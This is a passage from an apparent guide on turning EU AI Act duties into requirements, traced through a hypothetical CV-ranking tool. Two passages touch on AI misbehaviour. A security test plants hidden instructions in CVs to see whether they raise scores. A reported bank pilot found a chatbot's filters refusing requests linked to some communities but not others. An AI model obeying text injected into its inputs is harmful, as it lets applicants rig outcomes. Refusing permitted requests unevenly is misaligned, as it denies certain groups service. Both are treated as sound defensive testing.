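The last row of the table reflects a well-known argument about EU law. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) examines how courts decide discrimination cases. In a case of indirect discrimination, the claimant first has to show that a rule disadvantages a protected group. The employer can then try to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Judges have largely decided case by case which groups to compare, how large a gap matters and what evidence counts. Wachter and colleagues call this "contextual equality" and conclude that automating it may be impossible, because the law deliberately provides no fixed test.

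The *Seymour-Smith* litigation shows how far judges can differ over the same rule. British employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77% of men and 69% of women met that condition. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords looked at the figures over several years. A majority found that the rule disadvantaged women, but the court upheld it because the government had justified it. An engineer in 1985 could not have written a threshold that anticipated these rulings.

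Still, the argument leaves more room for specification than the paper's title suggests, because Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for courts. It compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, within categories such as applicants with similar qualifications. If a future pilot produced the 1,000 applications imagined for the fairness measures, women would be 33% of the people shortlisted and 41% of those rejected. Among qualified applicants, they would be 33% of both groups, so the disparity would disappear. A program can calculate these figures, but it can't decide whether the employer's definition of "qualified" is justified.

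The team can usually specify some ways to violate a norm like non-discrimination, but it can't write a list of tests that guarantees compliance. A tool that lowers a score when only the applicant's sex changes is almost certainly discriminating, but a tool that passes this test may still discriminate through a criterion about career breaks.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Engineers like to define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore what lies outside it. With fairness, they may then ignore the people and institutions that determine whether an outcome is fair. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from this habit:

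- framing: the team makes the scores fair and ignores what recruiters do with them;
- portability: it reuses a criterion developed for engineering jobs in Germany for care work in Portugal;
- formalism: it treats a formula as the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on matters like whether people can contest a decision;
- ripple effects: it overlooks how the tool changes the behaviour of people around it;
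- solutionism: it never asks whether the problem needs technology.

K, S ⊢ R offers some protection against the framing trap, provided K describes recruiters and employers accurately. It is weak against ripple effects. Suppose K includes the assumption that applicants usually have the skills they list. Once applicants learn how the tool works, some will copy phrases from the job description into their CVs, and launching S will have made K false. The mapping also doesn't address whether employers should rank people by their CVs, because it starts from a tool that does.

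The design may affect what the law requires. Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2021), in *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering*, argue that lawyers interpret a norm for a particular situation rather than from its text alone, and that in a software project the software requirements are part of that situation. The paper sets out a research plan and reports no results, but Article 14(3) of the AI Act is consistent with this argument. It requires oversight measures "commensurate" with the system's autonomy, which the team can't judge until it decides how autonomous the system will be. The team therefore can't finish interpreting the law before it starts designing.

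The practical response is for the team to specify what it can and name a person to judge the rest. In the example of the criterion that excludes more women than men, the tool could show the employer how many men and women each criterion excludes, and keep the vacancy closed until the hiring manager has confirmed or changed the criterion and recorded a reason. The team can test whether the figures are right and whether anyone can open a vacancy without a decision. The hiring manager, and ultimately a court, judges whether the decision is right.

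This is much better than leaving the question out or hiding it in a formula, but it has the same weakness as the recruiter's "confirm" button. A hiring manager who has confirmed 200 criteria in a row without changing one may not be judging them at all. The row needs its own domain assumptions about the manager's time, knowledge and authority, and somebody has to check them, because otherwise the company has only found someone to blame.

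### The dispute over mapping early

If so much stays open, a team might reasonably wait until it has an architecture. Compliance is non-negotiable, as people often reply, but the company only has to comply once the rules apply, which for the high-risk requirements is December 2027. That doesn't require anyone to fill in a table a year earlier.

The better argument for aligning requirements early is that some early choices are hard to undo. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built an experimental tool to rate job applicants, using models trained on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool disadvantaged women applying for technical jobs. Engineers could make the models neutral to particular words, but they couldn't rule out discrimination in other forms, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. Asking at the concept stage whose hiring decisions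 the models would learn from might have exposed the problem sooner, though nobody can show that it would have.

The choice of data can also put the model at legal risk. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board lists erasing an AI model among the measures authorities may order when a company developed it by processing personal data unlawfully. If the CV-ranking company trains on customers' records without a legal basis, it could lose the model as well as the records.

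Dainow and Brey want researchers to address ethical issues as early as possible. In *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross regulation in EU legislation*, Canavese (2026) describes "compliance-by-design", which means building legal requirements into development from the start, and warns that overlapping and fragmented laws make this difficult. These recommendations are sensible, but neither source measures the consequences of starting late.

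The evidence that early mapping saves money is weaker than is often assumed. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or about five times as much for small, non-critical systems. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) found no consistent or substantial increase across 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, though these all followed a disciplined development process, which may have kept late problems small. Both papers also cover software defects in general, whereas a legal mistake in the CV-ranking tool might require new training data, new contracts and another conformity assessment. Neither result is therefore much help in estimating what such a mistake would cost, and a company that uses the 100-fold figure to justify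 early mapping is probably relying on a number that doesn't apply.

There are also reasons to think that early mapping can do harm.

A full table or a high coverage figure can be mistaken for compliance. Even real compliance may protect job applicants less than they expect. Parviainen's (2026) dissertation, *AI and Algorithmic Recruitment Systems under EU Law*, is subtitled "Compliance Complexity and Inadequate Protection".

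An early table can also entrench a poor reading of the law, because people tend to build what the table specifies and stop asking where its requirements came from. *Requirements Fixation* (2014) offers some experimental evidence for this kind of narrowing. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve gave 42 participants the same list of wishes for a product, called "requirements" for one group and "ideas" for the other, and the "requirements" group produced significantly less original designs. The exercise was short and measured originality rather than legal or ethical quality, but the result suggests that a team should be careful about what it calls a requirement while the law is still unclear.

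Finally, the table may narrow ethics to what people can measure. New York City's bias audits, for instance, can leave out age and disability because the law doesn't require those figures. In the CV-ranking team's matrix, "applicants should not feel judged by a machine" became a deadline for answering objections. Kosenkov and colleagues report a related criticism from legal experts, who have called some methods of turning law into requirements naive because they keep one aspect of a regulation and drop the others.

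The case for starting early is strong for decisions that would be hard to reverse and fairly weak for everything else. For the CV-ranking tool, those decisions include where the training data come from, whether to depend on another company's model, and whether to accept video. The team should settle the legal questions behind these decisions before making them. Most other rows can stay open, and the team might label them "options" until somebody has decided. Language models can now draft a hundred requirements in an afternoon, so the main drawback of a long early table is the false confidence it may create.

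### First and later mappings compared

The EU-funded project TAS3 shows what can happen to a mapping as a design develops. Its partners built an architecture for sharing personal data securely between services and planned trials in employment and healthcare. They had to connect data protection law to technical requirements and to components, though the project was not about AI. *Requirements Assessment Report* (Gürses and Zannone, 2010) presents the third version of the project's requirements.

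In the first version, the partners wrote their requirements and mapped them to the architecture. The project's lawyers later refined 17 legal requirements into more than 60, probably in part by splitting broad duties into smaller ones. They then recorded how far the technical requirements fulfilled each legal one, in 61 distinct entries, some covering several legal requirements. The technical requirements completely fulfilled the legal ones in 11 entries and did not fulfill them at all in 23. Most of the rest were partial matches.

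At a workshop on these results, the partners changed the list again. They merged overlapping requirements, assigned most of the missing work to particular teams and added nine numbered legal requirements. One group of requirements concerned emergency access, in which a user who has been refused access to data overrides the refusal. The architecture already had a function for this, but nobody had specified whom to notify when someone used it. The new list covered the function and the notification.

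Different things closed different gaps.

| Gap in TAS3 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Integrity and confidentiality measures that the lawyers had marked as missing | The architecture team pointed to technical requirements that already covered them |
| A way to say when someone must delete data | The architecture team specified a simple language for such obligations |
| Telling recipients outside the network about limits on using the data | Still missing from the architecture in June 2010 |
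| Deciding which organisation takes on which oversight task | Left open until someone uses the system in a concrete setting |
| Stopping organisations from colluding to identify a user | Possibly beyond what technology can fully do; may need contracts and prosecutions |

An automated check also found 62 circular chains of dependencies among the project's technical requirements, such as A depending on B, B on C, and C on A. The partners removed the inconsistencies in about three rounds. By contrast, the field for conflicts between legal and technical requirements is empty in every entry. There may have been no conflicts, or the people grading fulfilment may not have looked hard for them. The project graded its own work and no outsider checked the grades, so its history is better evidence of how a mapping changes than of how lawful the result was.

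Priorities can shift even when the method stays similar. i4Q, a project on quality control in factories, asked its pilot partners twice to rate requirements for trustworthy software. Mayer (2023) reports in *Regulation and Trustworthy System v2* that error-free code, intuitive interfaces and ethical practice had become more important to the partners, while interoperability and version control had become less important. Mayer suggests that better technology and a clearer view of stakeholders' needs may explain the change. Some of the change could also be noise, since two surveys of a project's partners rarely agree exactly.

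The law also changes. AI4Media, a research network on AI in the media, published its initial legal analysis in February 2022. It dealt mainly with the GDPR and had no chapter on generative AI. ChatGPT appeared nine months later. By October 2023, *Final analysis of the legal and ethical framework of trusted AI* (Dutkiewicz and Krack, 2023) had added a long chapter on generative models, covering the Italian data protection authority's order against OpenAI and the European Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models. It also applied the law to three uses in the media, including fact-checking and facial recognition. These were legal analyses without a mapping to technical requirements, but they illustrate that even a final analysis can be provisional, since the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act when this one came out.

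### What the team can claim

Before the CV-ranking tool exists, the team has evidence about its own work but almost none about how the tool will behave, and the team's claims should reflect that. The table gives wording the team could use with a customer or funder.

| Claim | Can a preliminary alignment support it? | Model wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The team has considered and assigned the obligations it knows of | Yes, with the list attached | "As of 5 March 2027, we have identified 40 obligations that apply to the planned tool. Each has a named owner. Four still have no requirement." |
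| The design would meet a requirement under stated conditions | Yes, if someone has checked the argument | "If recruiters have three minutes for each CV and send rejections only through the tool, we expect the planned review screen to be sufficient." |
| The team has a reasoned interpretation of an open term | Yes, with the lawyer's reasons | "We take 'effectively' to mean that a recruiter reads every CV before rejecting it. No authority has confirmed this reading." |
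| The tool is fair | No | "We have chosen two fairness measures. We have not yet tested the tool against them." |
| The tool complies with the AI Act | No | "We cannot yet say whether the tool complies. We will complete a conformity assessment before we sell it." |

The first claim covers only the obligations the team knows of. If the team missed one when it reviewed the law, the claim is still true, but the tool may be unlawful. The list of obligations should therefore accompany the claim so that readers can look for what is missing.

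"Complies" also has a formal meaning. Under Article 47 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system draws up an EU declaration of conformity and thereby takes responsibility for compliance. A salesperson who writes "AI Act compliant" on a slide makes much the same promise without the conformity assessment to support it. "Aligned with the AI Act" isn't much safer, because the team may mean only that it has a table of article numbers, while the customer takes it to mean that the tool is legal.

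Some public projects are careful to present their early work as unfinished. DE4A's *Initial report on legal and ethical recommendations and best practices* says its positions "may not necessarily be conclusive" and announces an update. HEREDITARY (2024) calls its ethics report a comprehensive set of measures but says compliance is an ongoing effort by all partners. AEQUITAS, a project on fair AI, collected its first requirements using what it called a "very preliminary" version of its social and legal methods, according to CORDIS's *Assessment and Engineering of Equitable, Unbiased, Impartial and Trustworthy AI Systems*. FINDHR, which works on discrimination in hiring algorithms, listed its guide for software developers first as a "working draft" and then as a "draft" in CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*.

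Calling a statement "preliminary" is honest, but a customer can't tell from that word what might change. The CV-ranking team should add which version of the law it used, which assumptions matter most, and what date or event will make the statement outdated. For most of its claims, that event is the choice between the two designs.

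## Refining the mapping as the architecture is decided

In *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, Nuseibeh (2001) proposes a "twin peaks" model that gives requirements and architecture equal status. The team alternates between them, adding detail each time, but keeps its description of the problem separate from its description of the solution. Nuseibeh argues against starting with either one alone. A team that starts with requirements tends to freeze them artificially, and a team that starts with the architecture may end up with a system that restricts its users and is hard to change.

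For the CV-ranking tool, the team already knows that the architecture must store the reasons for each score. In the next round, it might specify that each reason must name something in the job description that the CV lacks. A model that returns only a number can't supply such a reason, so the team would add a component that compares the CV with the job description. The stored reasons are personal data, so adding this component would lead to a further requirement for when to delete them.

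Nuseibeh also recommends the model for projects that use off-the-shelf software, because the team can look at available products while it decides what to require. The company can give up an optional requirement that no product supports, but if no product allows it to meet a legal duty, it has to build the missing part or drop the feature.

The short article argues from experience with industrial projects and contains no measurements. It does not identify which kinds of requirements stay stable while a design changes. In the CV-ranking team's matrix, the obligations will probably change least and the acceptance criteria most.

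Later work on AI systems adds more peaks. *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) describes a system's context, data strategy, training and model as developing in parallel. In one of its examples, a camera's mounting position influences the minimum height of a person the system must detect. The CV-ranking tool has similar dependencies. If the team accepts scanned CVs, it needs scans in its test data, and perhaps a different CV reader and a new accuracy target.

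The team also has to divide requirements between the whole system and the model inside it. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 163 qualities from standards and earlier studies, sorted them into 80 groups and decided that testers could assess 44 of the groups on the machine learning component alone. Some of the others still lead to requirements for the component. For example, nobody can tell from a model alone whether it will run well alongside other software, but engineers can limit how much memory it uses. The four people sorting the groups agreed only moderately at first, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

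The requirement "Recruiters notice bad suggestions at their normal workload" applies to the whole CV-ranking system. A data scientist can't test it on the model, but can test a requirement derived from it, such as "The model returns a score and its reasons within two seconds." Without such derived requirements, people tend to test the properties they already know. When Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties they test or should test, accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and privacy appeared once.

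### When to reopen which rows

The team needs fixed points at which it rereads the matrix, because otherwise it may revise a row only after something has gone wrong.

| Review point | Rows to reopen | Evidence needed | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept | Rows that depend on the purpose, the users or the places of use | Statement of purpose; written answers from pilot customers | Product owner and lawyer |
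| Architecture | Rows with no component or a provisional one; unresolved conflicts | A component or organisational measure for each requirement, with the argument that it is enough | Lead engineer and product owner |
| Choice of model or supplier | Data governance, logging, explanation, robustness, security | Results on the team's own test CVs; supplier's documentation; draft contract | Lead engineer and lawyer |
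| Prototype test | Rows with a criterion but no result; assumptions about recruiters | Results by country and group; recruiters' real review times | Product owner |
| Release | Every legal duty without a passed test or completed check | Results for the version on sale; technical documentation; conformity assessment | Managing director |
| Operation | Rows affected by a complaint, an incident, a supplier's notice or a new law | Logs, complaints, repeated tests, the amended text | Product owner, with the lawyer for changes in law |

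A signature means the signer has seen the evidence and accepts the remaining gaps. The managing director signs at release because that is when the company declares that the tool conforms to the law.

A study of a large telecommunications product shows why testers should be involved long before release. *Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development* (Usman, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) examined how Ericsson handles requirements that apply to its whole portfolio of more than 100 products. Product managers select the requirements for a release, and system managers work out which parts of the product those requirements affect. Development teams implement them, and a separate unit verifies the result at the end. Participants considered interpretation the hardest part, and different units sometimes interpreted the same requirement differently. Such a disagreement is expensive to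 fix if it surfaces only at the final check.

Only eight practitioners took part, and they worked with company-wide rules rather than directly with statutes. Even so, the CV-ranking team could easily have the same problem. An engineer might build a review screen assuming that recruiters will check a sample of rejections, while the tester expects them to read every CV. The tester should attend the architecture review and agree on the interpretation with the engineer and the lawyer.

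Some testing can start before the team has chosen a model. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a method that includes a "demo API", a stand-in that imitates the model's expected behaviour so that other developers can keep working. A stand-in that returns invented scores would let the CV-ranking team test whether recruiters can reverse a rejection and whether the log records the reversal, but not whether the model is accurate or fair.

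The prototype test may need legal preparation if the team uses real vacancies. Under Article 60 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, a prospective provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it, alone or with prospective deployers, but must follow a testing plan. The team should therefore raise the test with its lawyer at the architecture review, well before the first applicants arrive.

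### From a duty to a piece of evidence

To fill in the evidence column, the team can borrow from the 2025 mapping of AI Act duties by Buscemi and colleagues, who built it in four steps.

1. They grouped the duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings: the seven HLEG principles, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The principles only serve to sort the duties and add none of their own.
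2. They divided the headings into 48 smaller requirements. Some are explicit in the Act, and the researchers inferred others to make checking possible.
3. For each one, they looked for an authoritative source on how organisations meet or check it. They used international standards, an audit manual and established GDPR procedures, and turned to research papers where these were not specific enough.
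4. They wrote and labelled the 66 verification activities.

For example, the mapping traces Article 14, on human oversight, to the heading "human agency and oversight", where one smaller requirement is to keep a human in the loop. The first activity under that requirement, "manual override", is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. The mapping labels this activity a control on processes and the final product, and cites research by Sheridan and colleagues for it.

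The researchers then applied the mapping to a system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The case was still in progress, and they present it as an illustration. They report that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and reclassify labels "during development". But the manual override activity concerns control during operation, so this evidence does not complete it. Likewise, an engineer's ability to change a score in the test database would not justify closing the row on reversals in the CV-ranking team's matrix.

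The mapping is still a good source of ideas for checks, and its authors expect others to adapt it. But the team should compare its citations with the law. It cites Article 18 for the duty to keep automatically generated logs, but that duty is in Article 19.

In the mapping's tables, 19 of the 66 activities at least partly concern the data or the model. The CV-ranking team will have trouble with many of these if another company owns the model.

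### Replacing the in-house scoring model

Suppose the team chooses the design with its own scoring model, trained on employers' past decisions. In May 2027, a general-purpose language model does better on the test CVs, and the company decides to buy access to it. The tool now sends each CV and job description over the internet to the supplier's application programming interface (API) and gets back a score and written reasons.

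Change-impact analysis identifies which requirements, components and tests such a change affects. The team first searches the matrix for the now-false assumption that it trains its own model, and for every row that lists the scoring model as a component. It then follows the links from those rows to other obligations and to conflicting requirements. For each row, the team decides whether to keep it, reword it, retire it or move it into the supplier contract. It also decides which new rows to add.

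Trace links won't reveal every effect of a change. *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020), a literature review, repeats a principle from Sculley and colleagues about systems that learn: "changing anything changes everything". For example, the team may not have linked the scoring model to the requirement that recruiters notice bad suggestions, but recruiters may disagree with the new model less often because it writes fluent reasons. The team can use the links to decide which rows to reread, but it should repeat all its tests of the tool's behaviour, including the one with planted CVs.

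| Row | Moves into the contract | Untestable as written | New requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data governance | Information on training data; no training on applicants' CVs | "The team has checked all training records for past bias" | The test CVs cover every country of sale and include career breaks |
| Logging | Fixed model versions; notice before the supplier withdraws one | "Scoring a logged CV again gives the same result" | The log holds the model version, the instructions sent and the reply, without CV text |
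| Explanation | Any technical information the supplier has on how the model reaches its output | "The reasons list the items that contributed most to the score" | Removing the experience named in a reason changes the score in the expected direction for at least 90% of 200 CVs |
| Robustness | Availability; notice of changes to the model | "The team tests every new version of the model before anyone uses it" | The tool scores 50 fixed CVs every day and alerts an engineer if the results change |
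| Security | Protection of the model and stored CVs; prompt notice of breaches | "Only the company's engineers can alter the model" | Hidden instructions in a CV do not improve its result |

**Data governance.** The company can't inspect the supplier's training records one by one. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models and to publish a summary of the training content. These help, but they don't show whether the model learned to mark down career breaks. Until the lawyer decides how much of Article 10 still applies to the company, the row on training data should read "under legal review". If the company later fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on hiring records, the original requirement will apply to those records.

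Using a model with freely downloadable weights wouldn't remove the need for an agreement with the supplier, because Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. In practice, a small company may struggle to get a signature from a developer that has never heard of it.

**Logging.** The test in which an engineer reconstructs 300 rejections from the log still works if the log holds enough information. Scoring the same CV again may not reproduce the original result, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and even the same version of a language model may give a different answer. The supplier may also keep its own copy of each request, so the contract has to limit how long the supplier stores applicants' data.

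**Explanation.** With many in-house models, the team could calculate how much each item in a CV contributed to the score. But a language model can write a plausible reason that has little to do with how it produced the score. The replacement test checks whether the reasons predict the tool's behaviour, which is useful but weaker than calculating each item's contribution.

It may be better to change the design again. If the general-purpose model only extracts skills and experience, and a fixed rule calculates the score from them, the team can once more list exactly what determined the score. The extraction can still be wrong, but a recruiter can compare it with the CV. This design would be close to the second of the team's original sketches.

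**Robustness.** The supplier can change its model even when the company releases nothing, so the team needs a daily check. It also needs a fallback for when the service is down, such as showing applications in order of arrival.

Two pilots in *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) suggest further tests. In the first, researchers and a Luxembourg bank's customer service team tested the bank's chatbot for bias with more than 100 challenges in three languages. They found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters refused some requests associated with certain communities and accepted similar requests associated with others. A CV-ranking tool could have the same problem if its model refuses to process a CV that mentions work at a sexual health clinic. The tool should send every refused CV to a recruiter instead of recording a low score, and the team should compare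 refusal rates between groups.

In the other pilot, the performance of a start-up's compliance tool differed significantly between English, Italian and French. The start-up had to pay for the model calls during testing, which limited how much the researchers could test. The CV-ranking company should budget for test calls before it signs. With 1,000 CVs in three layouts for each of five countries, the layout test alone takes 15,000 calls.

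**Security.** Some of the risk moves to the supplier, but applicants can now try to manipulate the model through their CVs. The team could add hidden instructions to 200 CVs and count how many suggested outcomes improve. It should run the test with and without the tool's own filters, as the MARLA researchers did for the start-up, to learn how much protection the filters provide.

The 2026 amendments also connect this row to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If the tool falls under that law and meets its relevant conditions, the AI Act treats the tool as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The article's accuracy and robustness requirements would still need their own evidence.

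The software company remains legally responsible for a requirement it moves into the supplier's contract, because it is still the provider of the CV-ranking tool. The row therefore stays in the matrix, with the clause number and a check that the supplier complies. If the supplier offers only standard terms that don't include notice of model changes, the lead engineer and the lawyer should not sign off at that review point.

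### A 95% target shared by two components

The change of model also raises the question of how to divide the tool's overall target between its parts. Suppose the tool must give the right result for 95% of applicants. A result is right if it puts the applicant on the side of the cut-off where experienced recruiters agreed they belong. The CV reader extracts the facts correctly from 97% of CVs, and the scoring model gives the right result for 95%. Both teams report that they have met the target.

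If the errors are independent and the tool is right only when both components are,

share of right results = 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215

The tool misses the target because it gives a wrong result for about 78 out of 1,000 applicants, and the target is at most 50.

The independence assumption matters fairly little here. If no CV suffers from both kinds of error, the tool is right for 100 − 3 − 5 = 92% of applicants. If the scoring model also gets wrong every CV that the reader gets wrong, the figure is 95%. So the tool can reach the target only in the most favourable case. (If the team measured the scoring model only on CVs that the reader had extracted correctly, the multiplication is exact without assuming independence.) The other assumption, that every reading error makes the result wrong, is more doubtful, because misreading an applicant's hobbies may not affect the result. The team should test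 the complete tool and use the multiplication for planning.

Averages can also hide which applicants the errors affect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 CVs are scans, and the reader is right for 89% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 97%. If the scoring model is equally accurate on both kinds, the tool is right for about 94% of applicants who send a typed file and 85% of those who send a scan.

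The team could improve either component, add review, narrow the purpose or renegotiate the target. For adding review, we assume that 60 of the 78 errors are wrong rejections, that recruiters reverse some of these, and that they make no new mistakes.

| Option | Share of right results | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the CV reader from 97% to 99% | 94.1%: fails | Even a perfect reader would only just reach 95% |
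| Improve the scoring model from 95% to 98% | 95.1%: passes | Recruiters may not agree with each other that often |
| Add review, with recruiters catching 40% of wrong rejections | 94.6%: fails | It takes time and finds too few errors |
| Add review, with recruiters catching 70% | 96.4%: passes | The result depends on each employer's staffing |
| Narrow the purpose to typed CVs | 94.1%: fails | Applicants with scans need another route |
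| Renegotiate the target to 92% | 92.2%: passes | About 30 more applicants in 1,000 get a wrong result than under the old target |

The two rows on review use figures from the oversight test. Recruiters who saw scores rescued 40% of the planted applicants, short of the 70% criterion. Review is therefore a poor way to meet the accuracy target unless the company first fixes the review screen. Relying on review would also make the company's declared accuracy figure depend on an assumption about the recruiters' workload.

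Renegotiating the 95% figure is legitimate if it was a guess. Lewis and colleagues expect tests of a component to feed back into decisions about the system, especially when the system's designers have asked for something unrealistic. But the company can only renegotiate its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy. The legal duty stays the same, and the tool's score is a bad reason for choosing 92%. The product owner should explain why the additional errors are acceptable and who bears them.

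Having recruiters assess the scans without a score and also improving the scoring model looks more promising than any single option. Without the scans, the reader's accuracy is 99%, so the scoring model only has to improve from 95% to 96% for the tool to reach 95%. Recruiters would spend ten hours per 1,000 applicants reading 200 scans at three minutes each. The team would also have to check that this separate process doesn't disadvantage people with scanned CVs, particularly if they tend to be older.

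### A change in the law on sensitive data

A change in the law can change a row even when the design stays the same. Suppose the team copied part of its matrix from a list written before July 2026, which cites Article 10(5) of the AI Act as the legal basis for collecting data on disability and ethnicity for bias tests. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and put the legal basis in a new Article 4a.

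The conditions are largely unchanged. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data "exceptionally", where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit re-use, control and document access, withhold the data from other parties, delete it on time and record why they needed it.

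The amendment extends the legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, though the new paragraph doesn't oblige them to look for bias. According to a recital, providers should be able to use the legal basis while they prepare for the high-risk requirements, so the company doesn't have to wait until December 2027.

The team can follow the change from the clause to the test.

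| Step | Updated entry |
| --- | --- |
| Clause | Article 4a(1), in place of the deleted Article 10(5) |
| Obligation | Examine the data for bias and correct it (Article 10(2)(f) and (g)); meet the conditions of Article 4a(1) if this takes sensitive data |
| Data requirement | Answers from 300 volunteers on disability and ethnicity, stored under a code instead of a name, used only for this test, and deleted once the team has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first |
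| Component | A separate store that two named employees can open; a test program that matches scores with answers inside the company |
| Test | An ordinary account cannot open the store; 1,000 recorded calls to the supplier contain none of the answers; an engineer finds no copies after the deletion date |

Following the chain exposes a problem with the team's earlier decision to have an outside body store the volunteers' answers, because Article 4a(1)(d) does not allow other parties to access such data. The lawyer might conclude that a contractor acting only on the company's instructions does not count as another party, but the wording is unclear on this point, so the team should reopen the decision before it recruits anyone. The lawyer also has to consider the calls to the model supplier, because a CV may itself mention a disability.

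The same condition affects the plan to pool results from several employers. An employer could now use Article 4a to compare the tool's scores with data on its own applicants, but it shouldn't send individual answers to the software company. The tool could instead calculate the figures on the employer's side and export only counts, such as "9 of 31 qualified disabled applicants shortlisted". This is a new functional requirement, and the team will also need to set a minimum group size because a count of one may identify someone.

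Some fairness tests don't depend on this article. Sex and age are not special categories of data under the GDPR, so comparing men with women needs only an ordinary legal basis. If the matrix has a single row for "bias data", the team should split it into special-category data and other data. Otherwise, the team may apply the strict conditions to both kinds or to neither.

### Getting legal changes into projects

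Someone has to notice an amendment before anyone can trace it. In a study led by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, Lai and colleagues found little sign of a reliable routine for noticing amendments. They used ten interviews of about an hour each to design the online survey that the 15 practitioners completed in early 2026.

Only one of the 15 respondents said their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements for the AI Act and was monitoring them. Six said their organisations were trying out measures or adapting processes, and four said theirs were systematically following developments. Almost half spent less than ten hours a month on mapping and checking legal obligations. Industry interviewees said people work on the Act as best they can alongside their normal deadlines. One participant wanted a tool to automatically identify relevant changes in the law.

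The researchers describe current practice as largely manual, although respondents used AI in controlled settings as often as they used checklists and wikis. Respondents were willing to let AI do more of the work. Two-thirds would let AI agents generate test cases and acceptance criteria, but only 40% would let them map the Act's obligations to requirements. The most popular arrangement was an AI assistant whose output a person must approve.

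A sample of 15 can't show how common any of this is. Each respondent accounts for about seven percentage points. Even in a random sample, a finding of one organisation in 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The researchers recruited through their own networks, mailing lists and social media, and they acknowledge that the sample leans towards organisations already interested in the Act. A third of the respondents came from research, and only a third worked in high-risk contexts. The answers are also self-reported, and organisations may be less prepared than their staff believe.

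It is still plausible that legal changes are passed on poorly, and a small company can reduce this problem cheaply. The CV-ranking company could have its lawyer check the cited articles for amendments once a month and give the product owner a list of the affected rows. For Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a search for "Article 10(5)" would have found the outdated citation in seconds, but only someone who read the new article would have spotted the problem with the outside body.
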